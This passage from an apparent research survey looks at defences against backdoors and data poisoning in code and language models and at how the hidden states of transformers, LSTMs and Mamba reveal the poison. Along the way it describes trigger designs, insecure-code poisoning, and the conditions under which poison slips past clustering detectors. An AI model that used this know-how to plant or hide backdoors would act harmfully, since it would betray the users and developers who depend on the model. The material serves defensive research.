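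Which token vectors can represent a whole text depends on the type of transformer. In an encoder such as CodeBERT, a model pre-trained on program code, every token can draw on every other, and a [CLS] token can represent the whole text. In a decoder, the type behind most chatbots, a token draws only on itself and the tokens before it, so a trigger in the middle of the text leaves all earlier vectors unchanged, and only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text. Encoder–decoder models such as CodeT5 read the input with the encoder and write the output with the decoder.

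Defenders can also average the vectors of all tokens, but the result depends on the length of the text. If a trigger shifts three token vectors by a distance of 1 in the same direction, the average shifts by 0.06 in a text of 50 tokens and by 0.003 in one of 1,000. Averages over fewer tokens also vary more, so short texts tend to lie further from the centre whether or not they are poisoned. However, a poisoned training sample also contains the attacker's output, which may change the average more than the trigger does if the model reads both.

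A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000, so a document of 1,000 tokens involves about 1,000 predictions but has no class label of its own. The defender therefore has to search the whole dataset at once. If 1% of the data is poisoned, the poisoned share stays at 1%, whereas it would rise to 9.1% within the target class of a ten-class dataset.

### A classifier of program code

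Code transformers that act as classifiers are the easiest to compare with the original image experiments. In *Measuring Impacts of Poisoning on Model Parameters and Neuron Activations*, Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2024) trained CodeBERT to decide whether code contains a defect, using changed variable names as triggers. The backdoor succeeded on 99.2% of triggered inputs, while accuracy on clean code fell only from 63.1% to 62.3%.

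They recorded 768 activations per sample at each of the 12 layers and ran k-means separately on each layer, with 50 clusters instead of the two used in Activation Clustering. The poisoned samples were spread across all the clusters in layers 0 to 5, but a large share of them fell into a single cluster in layers 6 to 11. Neither clean samples nor a model trained without poison showed this pattern, so the grouping probably comes from the backdoor rather than the unusual names.

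The team used five types of trigger, and a t-SNE plot of the [CLS] vectors showed about five groups of poisoned samples. One attack can therefore produce several clusters, as the image-warping attack WaNet did.

This is evidence for latent separability in a text transformer, but it is not a detector. Hussain and colleagues chose the number of clusters by hand and knew which samples were poisoned when they examined the clusters. They used test samples and reported no true or false positive rates. A defender would still need to identify the suspicious cluster among the 50.

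### Averaging over a source file

Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, tested Spectral Signatures on a 350-million-parameter decoder that completes program code. They averaged the last layer's hidden states over all tokens to get one vector per piece of text. If a file was too long for the model's input, they split it into pieces and used the highest outlier score among them.

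About 2.5% of the training samples were poisoned. For most attacks, removing the 2% of samples with the highest scores eliminated more than half of the poisoned samples, and removing about 3% eliminated 80%. At that point, between 62% and 82% of the removed samples were poisoned. Averaging over tokens did not prevent detection here, although the scores of clean and poisoned samples overlapped. In one case, finding every poisoned sample would have required discarding 85% of the data.

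One attack was much harder to detect. Its trigger contains numbers that specify which words the model copies from the prompt, so the malicious output differs from sample to sample. To catch 80% of this poison, the defender had to remove the top 67% of all samples (the paper's text gives 60%). Random removal would have required 80%, so the scores contained little information about the poison. However, in a preliminary test with 2% poisoning, this attack succeeded at most 23.4% of the time on the same model, so the detector may have failed because the model had barely learned the backdoor.

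### Retuning Spectral Signatures

Researchers who work on code often run Spectral Signatures with the top ten directions instead of only the top one, as in the original method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* tests whether this is a good choice. The model summarises a Python function in one sentence, and the backdoor makes it falsely describe any function containing the trigger as loading safely from the disk.

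The paper compares three kinds of trigger. A fixed trigger is always the same dead code (code that does nothing). A grammatical trigger is dead code generated with some random variation, and an adaptive trigger renames variables to suit each function. Without a defence, all three succeeded every time, even at 1% poisoning. The researchers then tried 28 settings of the detector, varying the number of directions (1 to 50), the source of the features (CodeBERT or CodeT5) and the share of data removed (10% or 15%). After each removal, they retrained the model and measured the attack success rate again.

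Each cell in the table gives the success rate after the standard defence, followed by the rate after the best setting the researchers found.

| Trigger | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0% / 0% | 98.3% / 28.1% | 100% / 42.1% |
| Grammatical | 0% / 0% | 100% / 4.3% | 100% / 99.0% |
| Adaptive | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 39.0% / 13.7% |

The paper reports that the standard setting is suboptimal in six of the nine cases and that retuning gives an average reduction of 41.67 percentage points. The table shows an improvement in only five cases, averaging 50 points. The researchers found the best settings by retraining and testing, so the second figure in each cell is what a defender could achieve with the right setting, not what they should expect.

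The number of directions matters most when there is little poison. At 1% poison, the average attack success rate after the defence was 10.8% with ten or more directions and 97.8% with three or fewer. This may be because, under the covariance formula for Spectral Signatures, the poison adds about a ninth as much variance at 1% as at 10% for the same gap between the clean and poisoned means. Ordinary differences between programs can then account for the first few directions, and the poison may appear only in a later one.

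At poisoned shares of 5% and 10%, the paper recommends few directions, but the evidence is weaker. The averages at 5% were 75.9% with few directions and 82.2% with many, and their confidence intervals overlap. A defender also does not know the poisoned share in advance.

Retraining for every setting is expensive, so researchers often compare settings by their true positive rate alone. Across all experiments, this rate had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the real effect of the defence. The paper recommends the share of clean samples among those that remain, which had a correlation of 0.76. Part of this advantage may come from comparing datasets with different amounts of poison. If a share p of the dataset is poisoned, and the detector finds a share t of that poison while removing a share r of all samples, the poisoned share of what remains is

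p(1 − t) / (1 − r).

On a single dataset, p is fixed and r was either 10% or 15%, so the two measures should rank the settings in nearly the same order. Surprisingly, their correlations at 5% poisoning were −0.05 and 0.57. Both measures require knowing which samples are poisoned, so they are more useful to researchers than to defenders.

Program length also affected detection, but in opposite ways for the two models. At 5% poisoning with the adaptive trigger, the poisoned functions missed using CodeBERT's features averaged 164 tokens, compared with 126 for those detected. With CodeT5, the missed functions were shorter, averaging 44 tokens compared with 59.

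A small test on Qwen2.5-Coder, a decoder with 1.5 billion parameters, used 1% poisoning. Increasing the number of directions from 10 to 50 halved the remaining success rate of the adaptive trigger (from 25% to 12.5%) and the grammatical trigger (from 100% to 50%). The fixed trigger still succeeded every time. Advice derived from CodeBERT and CodeT5 therefore applies only partly to a newer type of model.

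### Poison without a trigger

The weakest published results for Activation Clustering on transformers are in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025), which tests models that write Python code from English descriptions. Improta poisoned the training data by replacing secure code with vulnerable code that does the same job, leaving the descriptions essentially unchanged. The model learns to produce vulnerable code for certain kinds of request. The attack uses no trigger, so it is not a backdoor in the usual sense.

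The training set had 1,200 samples, of which 0% to 20% were poisoned. Improta tested CodeBERT with an added decoder, CodeT5+, and AST-T5, which also uses the grammatical structure of code. The results for Spectral Signatures are consistent with removing a fixed number of samples, about 120, which explains its 10% false positive rate on clean data for all three models. If samples were flagged at random, the share of them that were poisoned would be about the same as in the whole dataset. The table compares this baseline with the share of flagged samples that were actually poisoned.

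| Poisoned share of dataset | Random selection | CodeBERT | CodeT5+ | AST-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 14% | 7% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 21% | 8% |
| 15% | 15% | 7% | 42% | 9% |
| 20% | 20% | 3% | 50% | 25% |

Detection was clearly better than chance only on CodeT5+. On CodeBERT, the poisoned samples were less unusual than the clean ones at every poisoning rate above 5%. Improta attributes this to poor representations, since CodeBERT also generated the worst code of the three models.

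The choice of features may be a more basic problem. For Spectral Signatures, Improta used the output of the encoder, which takes the description as input. The attacker changes the code but not the description, so the encoder's output is the same whether the description is paired with secure or vulnerable code. The method could at most detect that the attacker had chosen unusual descriptions.

For Activation Clustering, Improta reduced the dimensionality of the activations with PCA or t-SNE, then formed two clusters with k-means or a method that repeatedly merges the nearest groups. On clean data, the false positive rate ranged from 1% to 61%, with the highest rate for CodeT5+ with t-SNE and k-means. AST-T5 reached 55% with PCA and k-means. With only two clusters, a rate above 50% means the detector flagged the larger one, whereas the original method treats the smaller one as suspect.

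With 20% poisoning, the best F1 scores were 0.34 for CodeT5+ and 0.40 for AST-T5. Flagging every sample would have scored 0.33, so clustering added little. Semgrep, a program that searches code for known insecure patterns without a neural network, scored 0.70.

These results show that Activation Clustering can raise many false alarms on clean generative data. They provide much less evidence about latent separability in backdoored transformers, because the models had no trigger to learn. They also do not include a convolutional network trained on the same task, so they do not isolate the effect of the architecture.

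### Clustering the responses

In the code-summarisation experiments, every poisoned sample had the same false summary, so a search for repeated summaries would have found them without a model or any features. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) developed this idea into a detector called RFTC. It clusters the words of the responses instead of a model's activations, so it needs neither class labels nor a model trained on the poisoned data.

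Their main tests used Chinese–English translation and question answering. The attacker adds a trigger to the input and a phrase such as "Get out of my way!" to the response. RFTC first filters the dataset with a small reference model trained for the same task:

1. The reference model produces its own response to each input.
2. The detector splits the training response into sentences and measures how many of each sentence's two-word sequences also occur in the reference response.
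3. If the sentence with the least overlap falls below a threshold, the sample is suspicious.

Splitting the response prevents a long, correct translation from hiding a short malicious sentence. The detector then turns each suspicious response into a vector with TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). In its basic form, the entry for a word is

number of times it occurs in the response × log(N / n),

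where N is the number of responses and n is the number that contain the word. A word found in every response gets a weight of zero, and a rare word gets a high one. Finally, k-means divides the vectors into as many as ten clusters. Clean responses differ widely, while responses with the same malicious phrase have something in common. RFTC therefore keeps the cluster whose members lie furthest from their centre on average and removes all the others.

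On the full translation datasets, the method found 96.2% to 99.8% of the poisoned samples, with a reported false positive rate of 0.0%. The seven-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 no longer produced the malicious phrases after training on the remaining data.

The filter also makes clustering easier by raising the share of poisoned samples. In one test on 10,000 translations, 100 had a trigger based on sentence structure. The filter kept all 100 and about 1,455 of the 9,900 clean samples, which raised the poisoned share from 1% to 6.4%. Clustering then found 99.0% of the poisoned samples without false alarms. Without the filter, clustering found just as many but wrongly flagged 43.8% of the clean samples.

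With rare words as triggers, RFTC found only 65.4% of the poisoned samples at the lowest injection rate. That attack used three malicious phrases, and RFTC would find about this share if clustering isolated two of them and left the third in the clean cluster. The method also raised false alarms on three unpoisoned datasets, removing 4.7%, 0.04% and 9.4% of the samples.

RFTC depends on correct answers being similar to each other and on malicious responses sharing words. A reference translation is useful because good translations resemble each other, but two good answers to an open question may have little in common. Vulnerable code that differs from sample to sample, as in Improta's dataset, might not form a cluster. RFTC never examines the backdoored model's activations, so its success does not show that poisoned samples are separable there.

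### A detector that transfers between backdoors

Another way to work without labels in a new dataset is to learn from a known backdoor. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked for features that different backdoors share. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that convert a model's activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number measures the strength of one feature, and the lists in this study have roughly 16,000 to 131,000 entries.

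To find the features of a backdoor, the researchers ran the same triggered prompts through a clean model and its backdoored version. For each feature i, they computed the average difference

Δᵢ = average of (zᵢ in the backdoored model − zᵢ in the clean model),

where zᵢ is the strength of the feature. They kept the ten features with the largest differences, positive or negative. In Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, five features appeared in the top ten for at least two of three backdoors. One backdoor made the model answer harmful requests, one made it refuse to work without a password, and one made it print a threatening message.

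The shared features also affected backdoors that the researchers had not used to find them. Suppressing one feature completely stopped a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests. Amplifying another produced unsafe advice on 78% of prompts that contained no trigger. Suppression was less effective against a backdoor written directly into the weights, where suppressing any one feature reduced the success rate by at most 42%.

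To detect backdoors, the team trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the ten features of the harmful-request backdoor to distinguish prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. They then applied it to other backdoors without retraining. Its average AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across the six models. It outperformed the simpler transferred methods on five of the models, but two of those methods beat it on Qwen3-32B. A single feature reached an AUC of 0.87 on one model, though a defender would presumably need labelled examples to know which feature to use.

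This method uses supervised learning rather than clustering. The researchers needed a known trigger and a clean copy of the model to select the features, and labelled prompts to train the classifier. Clustering detectors have to find the poisoned group without any of these. The classifier also flags triggered prompts while the model is in use, rather than poisoned samples in the training set.

A defender could still use these features for clustering by computing the same ten numbers for every training sample and running DBSCAN or k-means on them, which would avoid the problems of very long vectors. The experiments do not test this approach, and an AUC of 0.6 to 0.8 suggests considerable overlap between triggered and clean text.

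### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Clustering language-model data may be hardest when the dataset is very large. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. Larger models received more clean training data, but the number of poisoned documents was 100, 250 or 500 regardless of model size.

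The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The table shows how this affects a detector that treats the whole dataset as one group, assuming that clean documents are as long as the poisoned ones, about 1,680 tokens. The first row is a hypothetical fine-tuning set, and the last two correspond to the models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The third column uses the earlier estimate of the gap that k-means needs to isolate the poison, where σ is the standard deviation along the widest direction.

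| Documents in total | Share of 250 poisoned documents | Gap needed by k-means | Clean documents flagged at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 5.1σ | About 100 |
| 7.1 million | 0.0035% | 135σ | 71,000 |
| 155 million | 0.00016% | 630σ | 1.5 million |

K-means would almost certainly fail in the last two rows. Spectral Signatures has a similar problem. For the same gap between the means, the poison adds about 6,000 times less variance in the last row than at 1% poisoning, so even 50 directions might be too few.

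Density-based clustering depends less on proportions. CCA-UD needs 20 neighbouring points to form a cluster, whatever the size of the dataset, and the 250 documents are well above that number. But they would have to stay close together, and apart from the clean documents, in a two-dimensional map of 155 million points. CCA-UD also flags every outlier, so if even one clean document in 10,000 were an outlier, it would raise about 15,500 false alarms.

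A filter like the one in RFTC could increase the poisoned share before clustering. To raise it to 10% in the last row, the filter would have to keep all 250 poisoned documents but only about 2,250 clean ones, or about one in 69,000. The reference model in the translation test kept about one in seven. For this attack, a search for nonsensical text might be selective enough, since each poisoned document contains at least 400 random tokens. That search would not work for a backdoor with fluent output.

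Defenders have a better chance of detecting backdoors in fine-tuning data because the datasets are usually much smaller. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on the amount of clean data. A clustering detector that works on a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples could therefore fail on a set of one million, even though the same poisoned examples would still install the backdoor.

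The AI company Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, warns that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour learned during pre-training. It also calls for defences that work at scale even when the number of poisoned samples stays constant. None of the clustering experiments on text and code described above tested a poisoned share below 1%.

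## Recurrent networks: hidden states that change over time

Transformers have largely replaced recurrent networks for text and code, and the main studies of backdoors in recurrent hidden states date from 2019 to 2021. The subject is relevant again because state-space models such as Mamba also update a state step by step. A defender who clusters feature vectors from either kind of network has to choose a time step as well as a layer.

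### Gates and memory cells

A simple recurrent network computes a new hidden state at every step and soon loses information about early inputs. In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the LSTM (long short-term memory) network, which adds a second vector, the cell state c_t, to hold information for longer. Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models*, give the equations for one step, shown here with simpler names for the weights:

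i_t = sigmoid(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t−1} + b_i)

f_t = sigmoid(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t−1} + b_f)

o_t = sigmoid(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t−1} + b_o)

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t−1} + b_c)

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

Here x_t is the current input, h_t is the hidden state, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the first three vectors act as gates. The input gate i_t sets how much new information enters each cell. The forget gate f_t sets how much of the old content stays, so a value of 1 keeps everything and 0 erases it. The output gate o_t sets how much of the cell appears in the hidden state. The network recomputes all three gates at every step, so how long a cell keeps information depends on the text that follows.

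Suppose a trigger word adds 1 to a cell. Each later step multiplies this contribution by the forget gate. If the gate is always 0.9, about 0.5% of the contribution is left after 50 steps (0.9⁵⁰). If the gate is always 0.999, about 95% is left. This calculation ignores the trigger's indirect effect through the hidden state, which influences the later gates and the new information that enters the cells.

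Many text classifiers use only the last hidden state, so a working backdoor must change that state, just as it must change the final [CLS] vector in a vision transformer. But this change may only add evidence for the target class. For example, an LSTM could respond to the trigger by storing "negative review" in the same cells it uses for ordinary negative reviews, and then forget the trigger. The last states of poisoned samples would then resemble those of clean negative reviews, even if the backdoor worked every time.

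### One vector from many states

The table compares three simple ways to reduce the states to one vector, using a 100-word text in which word 50 adds 1 to an otherwise empty cell.

| Vector to cluster | Effect of the trigger, forget gate 0.9 | Effect of the trigger, forget gate 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Last state | 0.005 | 0.95 |
| Mean over all steps | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Maximum over all steps | 1 | 1 |

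The last hidden state is better if the trigger's effect lasts until the end of the text, and the mean of all the states is better if the effect fades quickly. The maximum preserves the trigger's full effect in both cases, but it also preserves other brief peaks, and longer texts have more of them.

Many LSTM classifiers are bidirectional. A second LSTM reads the text from end to start, and the model joins the two results. In a 100-word text, the trigger is therefore at most about 50 steps from the end of one of the readings.

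In recurrent encoder–decoder models, the defender can also use the encoder's final states, the decoder's states, or the context vectors. An attention mechanism computes a new context vector for each output word as a weighted mean of the encoder's states, so a sample with four output words has four context vectors.

Joining the hidden states from all steps preserves the whole trajectory, but with 512 numbers per step, a 128-token text gives a vector of 65,536 entries. Texts of different lengths also give vectors of different lengths, and a trigger at word 10 changes different entries from the same trigger at word 60. Two poisoned samples may therefore be no closer to each other than to clean ones.

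### Spectral Signatures on program code

In *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020) compared several of these choices. Their two models predict a function's name from its code. One is a sequence-to-sequence (seq2seq) model with a two-layer bidirectional LSTM, which reads up to 128 tokens in order. The other, code2seq, parses the program into a syntax tree and encodes a sample of the paths between its leaves, one path at a time. The training sets contained about 490,000 Java functions and 408,000 Python functions.

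The triggers were fixed or grammatical pieces of dead code, as in the later tests on code summarisation. In half of the experiments, the backdoor made the model output the name "create entry" for every triggered function. In the other half, it made the model put "new" in front of the correct name, so each poisoned sample had a different output.

The researchers changed Spectral Signatures in three ways. Function names are not a short list of classes, so they searched the whole dataset at once instead of one label at a time. They also scored each sample along the ten directions of greatest variation instead of one,

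s(x) = ‖(R(x) − R̂)Vᵀ‖,

where the rows of V are the ten directions. For context vectors, a sample's score is the highest among all its vectors. If a share ε of the data was poisoned, they removed the 1.5ε of samples with the highest scores.

The table gives the percentage of poisoned samples that each version removed. The first number in each cell is for the encoder's output and the second for the context vectors. In seq2seq, the encoder's output is its final hidden and cell states. In code2seq, it is the mean of all path encodings.

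| Output and trigger | Poisoned | seq2seq, Java | seq2seq, Python | code2seq, Java | code2seq, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "create entry", fixed | 1% | 99.6 / 0 | 100 / 56.6 | 0 / 64.5 | 0.4 / 96.6 |
| "create entry", fixed | 5% | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 17.6 / 96.9 | 4.5 / 97.3 |
| "create entry", grammatical | 1% | 3.9 / 0 | 99.8 / 35.7 | 0 / 34.2 | 0.5 / 83.8 |
| "create entry", grammatical | 5% | 99.9 / 100 | 100 / 99.9 | 6.0 / 96.0 | 4.5 / 97.2 |
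| "new" + name, fixed | 5% | 48.2 / 99.8 | 99.9 / 92.4 | 12.9 / 96.7 | 4.2 / 97.3 |
| "new" + name, fixed | 10% | 97.2 / 98.6 | 99.9 / 99.9 | 31.9 / 97.7 | 7.6 / 97.6 |
| "new" + name, grammatical | 5% | 98.6 / 6.7 | 99.8 / 97.4 | 4.1 / 93.0 | 5.4 / 96.9 |
| "new" + name, grammatical | 10% | 99.0 / 93.7 | 99.9 / 93.2 | 27.1 / 97.6 | 13.7 / 97.5 |

Removing samples at random would catch 1.5%, 7.5% and 15% of the poison at the three poisoning rates. The detector caught far more than this in almost every case when it used the LSTM encoder's final states, and it caught at least 99.6% in seven of the eight Java and Python tests with "create entry". In the eighth test, which used the grammatical trigger at a 1% poisoning rate in Java, the attack succeeded on 97.2% of triggered inputs and the detector found almost none of the poison.

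The encoder's output did not work for code2seq. In Python, it did worse than random removal in all eight tests. This output is an average over many paths, and the trigger probably affects only some of them, so averaging dilutes it, just as averaging patch tokens dilutes a sticker. The decoder uses attention to select the relevant paths, and its context vectors contained a much clearer trace of the trigger. A defender who took the representation that worked better for one model and used it on the other would have missed much of the poison at low poisoning rates.

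Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi also tried other vectors on the Java LSTM. The table again gives the percentage of poisoned samples removed.

| Vector | "create entry", fixed, 5% | "create entry", grammatical, 5% | "new" + name, fixed, 10% | "new" + name, grammatical, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder output | 100 | 99.99 | 97.2 | 99.0 |
| All context vectors | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 93.7 |
| Mean context vector | 100 | 99.99 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
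| All decoder states | 100 | 99.99 | 24.0 | 53.0 |
| Mean decoder state | 100 | 99.99 | 29.0 | 37.6 |
| Mean input embedding | 3.2 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.0 |

The input embeddings, which represent the tokens before the LSTM processes them, were never enough to detect the poisoned samples. Every later vector was enough when the backdoor always produced the output "create entry". When the backdoor only added the word "new", averaging the context vectors brought the detection rate below the 15% expected by chance. This backdoor changes one output word, so most of the averaged vectors belong to words it leaves unchanged. Poisoned names are also one word longer, and averages over more words vary less, which may explain why poisoned samples looked less unusual than clean ones.

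In the Python results for "new", the attack's success rate may understate what the LSTM had learned. The attack counted as successful only if the rest of the name was also right, so a model that had learned to write "new" but got another word wrong would count as a failure. This may explain why the attack succeeded at most 18.6% of the time, while the detector found at least 99.8% of the poison using the encoder's final states. Those two figures otherwise seem to contradict the rule that a detector finds only what the model has learned.

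Some conditions favoured the defender. The researchers knew ε and used it to decide how many samples to remove. If the removed samples include all the poisoned ones, they also include about 0.5% of the clean samples at 1% poisoning and 5.6% at 10%. The researchers also put the fixed trigger at the beginning of the function. The backward LSTM reads the beginning last, so few later inputs could overwrite the trigger's effect on its final state. The high detection rates therefore do not show that a trigger in the middle of a long file would still be detectable in the final state.

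Detecting most of the poisoned samples did not always remove the backdoor. With the grammatical trigger at a 5% poisoning rate, detection using code2seq's context vectors found 96.0% of the poisoned samples in Java. That left about 1,000 poisoned samples among more than 470,000, and the retrained model still produced "create entry" for 31.6% of triggered inputs.

### The same attack on an LSTM and a transformer

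*You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to directly comparing a recurrent network with a transformer. The paper tests an attack on two models that suggest the next piece of code to a programmer. Pythia is an LSTM, and the other model is based on GPT-2, a transformer. The attack makes the model suggest an insecure option, either ECB, a weak encryption mode, or SSLv3, an outdated protocol for secure connections. The trigger is the point in a program where the developer would normally make this choice, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the victim's code. In the targeted version, the model is meant to make the insecure suggestion only in files with features of a particular project or developer.

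The researchers ran Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures on the last hidden state for each token sequence. They gave the defender files from the attacker's poisoning set, which the original Activation Clustering does not need and a real defender would not have. Each cell gives the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate, as percentages.

| Attack | Activation Clustering, Pythia | Activation Clustering, GPT-2 | Spectral Signatures, Pythia | Spectral Signatures, GPT-2 |
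|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECB, all files | 100 / 87.5 | 86.0 / 81.0 | 39.0 / 54.8 | 80.0 / 83.2 |
| SSLv3, all files | 100 / 33.6 | 75.0 / 45.0 | 98.0 / 20.5 | 43.0 / 48.8 |
| ECB, targeted | 100 / 54.9 | 92.3 / 41.2 | 42.3 / 50.1 | 82.7 / 89.8 |
| SSLv3, targeted | 99.7 / 44.5 | 73.0 / 42.9 | 100 / 17.8 | 57.0 / 57.2 |

A detector that flags samples at random has equal true and false positive rates. By that standard, Spectral Signatures was useless on GPT-2 in all four tests and useful on Pythia only against the SSLv3 attacks. Schuster and colleagues conclude that both defences would discard much of the legitimate training data and still keep many poisoned files. Even the 20.5% false positive rate in the second row is too high to be practical. In a corpus of 100,000 files, 800 of them poisoned, the detector would flag about 20,000 clean files along with 784 poisoned ones.

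The ECB attack on all files is a poor test on Pythia because it barely worked there. When the attacker fine-tuned the finished model on poisoned files, ECB became the top suggestion in 0.1% of cases on Pythia and 100% on GPT-2. When the attacker only added files to the training data, the rates were 0% on Pythia and 100% on GPT-2.

The SSLv3 attack on all files is a fairer comparison because, after fine-tuning, it succeeded about equally often on both models. SSLv3 was the top suggestion in 92.7% of cases on Pythia and 93.0% on GPT-2, although poisoning the training data alone gave 39.5% and 90.5%. Both detectors found more of the poisoned samples on Pythia, the LSTM, than on GPT-2, and raised fewer false alarms. This is some evidence that the LSTM's last state separates poisoned samples better, but the models differ in other ways too, including that Pythia processes a program's syntax tree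 and GPT-2 its raw text.

The results for Activation Clustering on Pythia also suggest why it failed. It put almost all the poisoned samples in one cluster, along with between a third and nearly nine-tenths of the clean ones. K-means had apparently split the files by some difference larger than the one between poisoned and clean. The poisoned samples may still have formed a small dense group within that cluster, which DBSCAN could find if the gap around it were wide enough. But their similarity may not have come from the backdoor, since they all contained similar lines of code and stayed together even under the ECB attack that Pythia had hardly learned.

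### An agent that remembers the trigger

In a text classifier, the trigger's effect has to last only until the end of the text, but Yang and colleagues built an LSTM agent in which a trigger that appears for one step changes behaviour from then on. The agent crosses a grid from bottom to top while avoiding holes, and sees only the squares around it. In training, it was normally rewarded for reaching the top right corner. In some runs, a trigger appeared at a random step, and after that the agent was rewarded for reaching the top left corner instead. On a 19 by 19 grid with 19 holes, the trained agent went to the top right corner in 96.2% of runs without the trigger and to the top left in 99.4% of runs with it.

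They then recorded the internal states over 350 runs, with the trigger always at step 12, and found three kinds of cell. Some changed sharply for a few steps and returned to normal. Others did not react noticeably. A third group shifted and stayed that way long after the trigger had gone, a pattern the researchers call a step response. A clean agent had cells of the first two kinds but none of the third. Changing the values of the shifted cells by hand switched the backdoored agent's destination without affecting its ability to avoid holes.

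These responses affect which vector is best to cluster. A maximum over time would pick up the brief reactions, which also occurred in the clean agent and so do not indicate a backdoor. A late state would capture the step responses, but the researchers suspect the LSTM stores such information in very few cells. Their agent had 96 units. Suppose three of them shift by two standard deviations and the rest vary independently. The average squared distance is then 192 between two clean runs and 204 between a clean and a triggered run, so the typical distance grows by only about 3%. Clustering could easily miss this shift, even if it completely controls the agent's destination.

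An attacker could also add a second trigger that returns the agent to normal. A defender who looked only at the last state would then be unlikely to notice the attack.

The cells sometimes shifted without a trigger. On a 23 by 23 grid with no holes, the backdoored agent always went to the attacker's corner, apparently because unusually uniform observations changed the same cells between steps 23 and 30. Yang and colleagues suggest monitoring the internal states for abnormal values and resetting them, but did not test this. They expect clean agents may also need lasting shifts in some situations, such as a long detour, so such a shift alone would not prove that a model has a backdoor. In their setup, the attacker trains the agent, so the defender has no poisoned dataset to search.

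### Finding the trigger word instead of the sample

For text classifiers, two early methods used hidden states to look for trigger words. Chen and Dai (2020), in *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification*, gave every word wᵢ in a training text the score

f(wᵢ) = ‖hᵢ − hᵢ₋₁‖∞ + ‖h_last − h′_last‖∞,

where h′_last is the final hidden state after deleting the word, and ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute entry of a vector. The first term measures the immediate change and the second what remains of it at the end. A word that the network notices and soon forgets scores high only on the first.

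The method keeps the five highest-scoring words of each text and counts how often each occurs with each label. It then looks for a word with a high average score f̄ that also occurs often enough, by ranking the words according to

g = f̄ × log₁₀(n) × log₁₀(s/n),

where n is the number of texts that contributed the word and s is a constant. With the settings for 25,000 film reviews, a word from 500 reviews has a factor of about 11, and one from three reviews about 3. The rare word would need an average score almost four times as high to outrank the other. The defender removes every text that has the top-ranked word among its five and trains again.

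The tests used bidirectional LSTMs, four datasets and six trigger sentences, such as "time flies like an arrow". The method removed between 91.8% and 100% of the poisoned samples, and at least 90.4% of the texts it removed were poisoned. On the film reviews, poisoned samples made up only about 3.8% of the target class, and the method still found at least 98% of them. The method always removes some texts, so it also discarded between 0.9% and 6.9% of the texts in clean versions of the four datasets.

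The method works because all the poisoned texts share a word. It does not need a common direction in the hidden states or a cluster of samples, so its success is little evidence for or against latent separability. A trigger based on sentence structure would presumably defeat it. Computing the score is also slow, because the network has to process each text again for every deleted word, which means nearly six million passes for 25,000 reviews averaging 231 words. Chen and Dai observe that Activation Clustering was designed for convolutional networks, but they report no test of it on their LSTMs.

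In *Text backdoor detection using an interpretable RNN abstract model*, Fan, Si and colleagues (2021) argue that detectors for images do not carry over to recurrent networks. They say a recurrent layer does not map different inputs into the same feature space, so a defender cannot match a trigger to particular activations. If so, recurrent networks would violate the assumption that each entry of the vector always has the same role. This objection is probably too strong for final states, because those worked well in the seq2seq model.

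Their own method, InterRNN, turns the network into a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. An earlier paper, *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (2019), had used a related automaton to detect texts with small changes that cause misclassification, but not to detect backdoors. Building such an automaton requires treating many similar hidden states as one, which is a kind of clustering. It groups the hidden states at individual points within texts, whereas Activation Clustering groups whole training samples.

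InterRNN uses the automaton to explain each decision and looks for words that behave differently in backdoored and normal sentences. *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes what appears to be the same method. The method estimates the importance of each word, then inserts a suspicious word into clean sentences and measures how much the predicted probabilities change. If they change much more than they do with similar words, the method treats the word as a trigger. Like the keyword method, it depends on the trigger consisting of particular words.

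### State-space models

State-space models such as Mamba process a sequence one element at a time but run faster than transformers on long inputs. Vision Mamba applies the idea to images by reading the patches in order. Wu and Zhang (2025), in *BadViM*, give its update as

h_i = A_i h_{i−1} + B_i x_i,

where x_i is the current patch and the model computes A_i and B_i from the input. A_i has the role of the LSTM's forget gate, so the effect of a sticker on one patch can fade in the same way.

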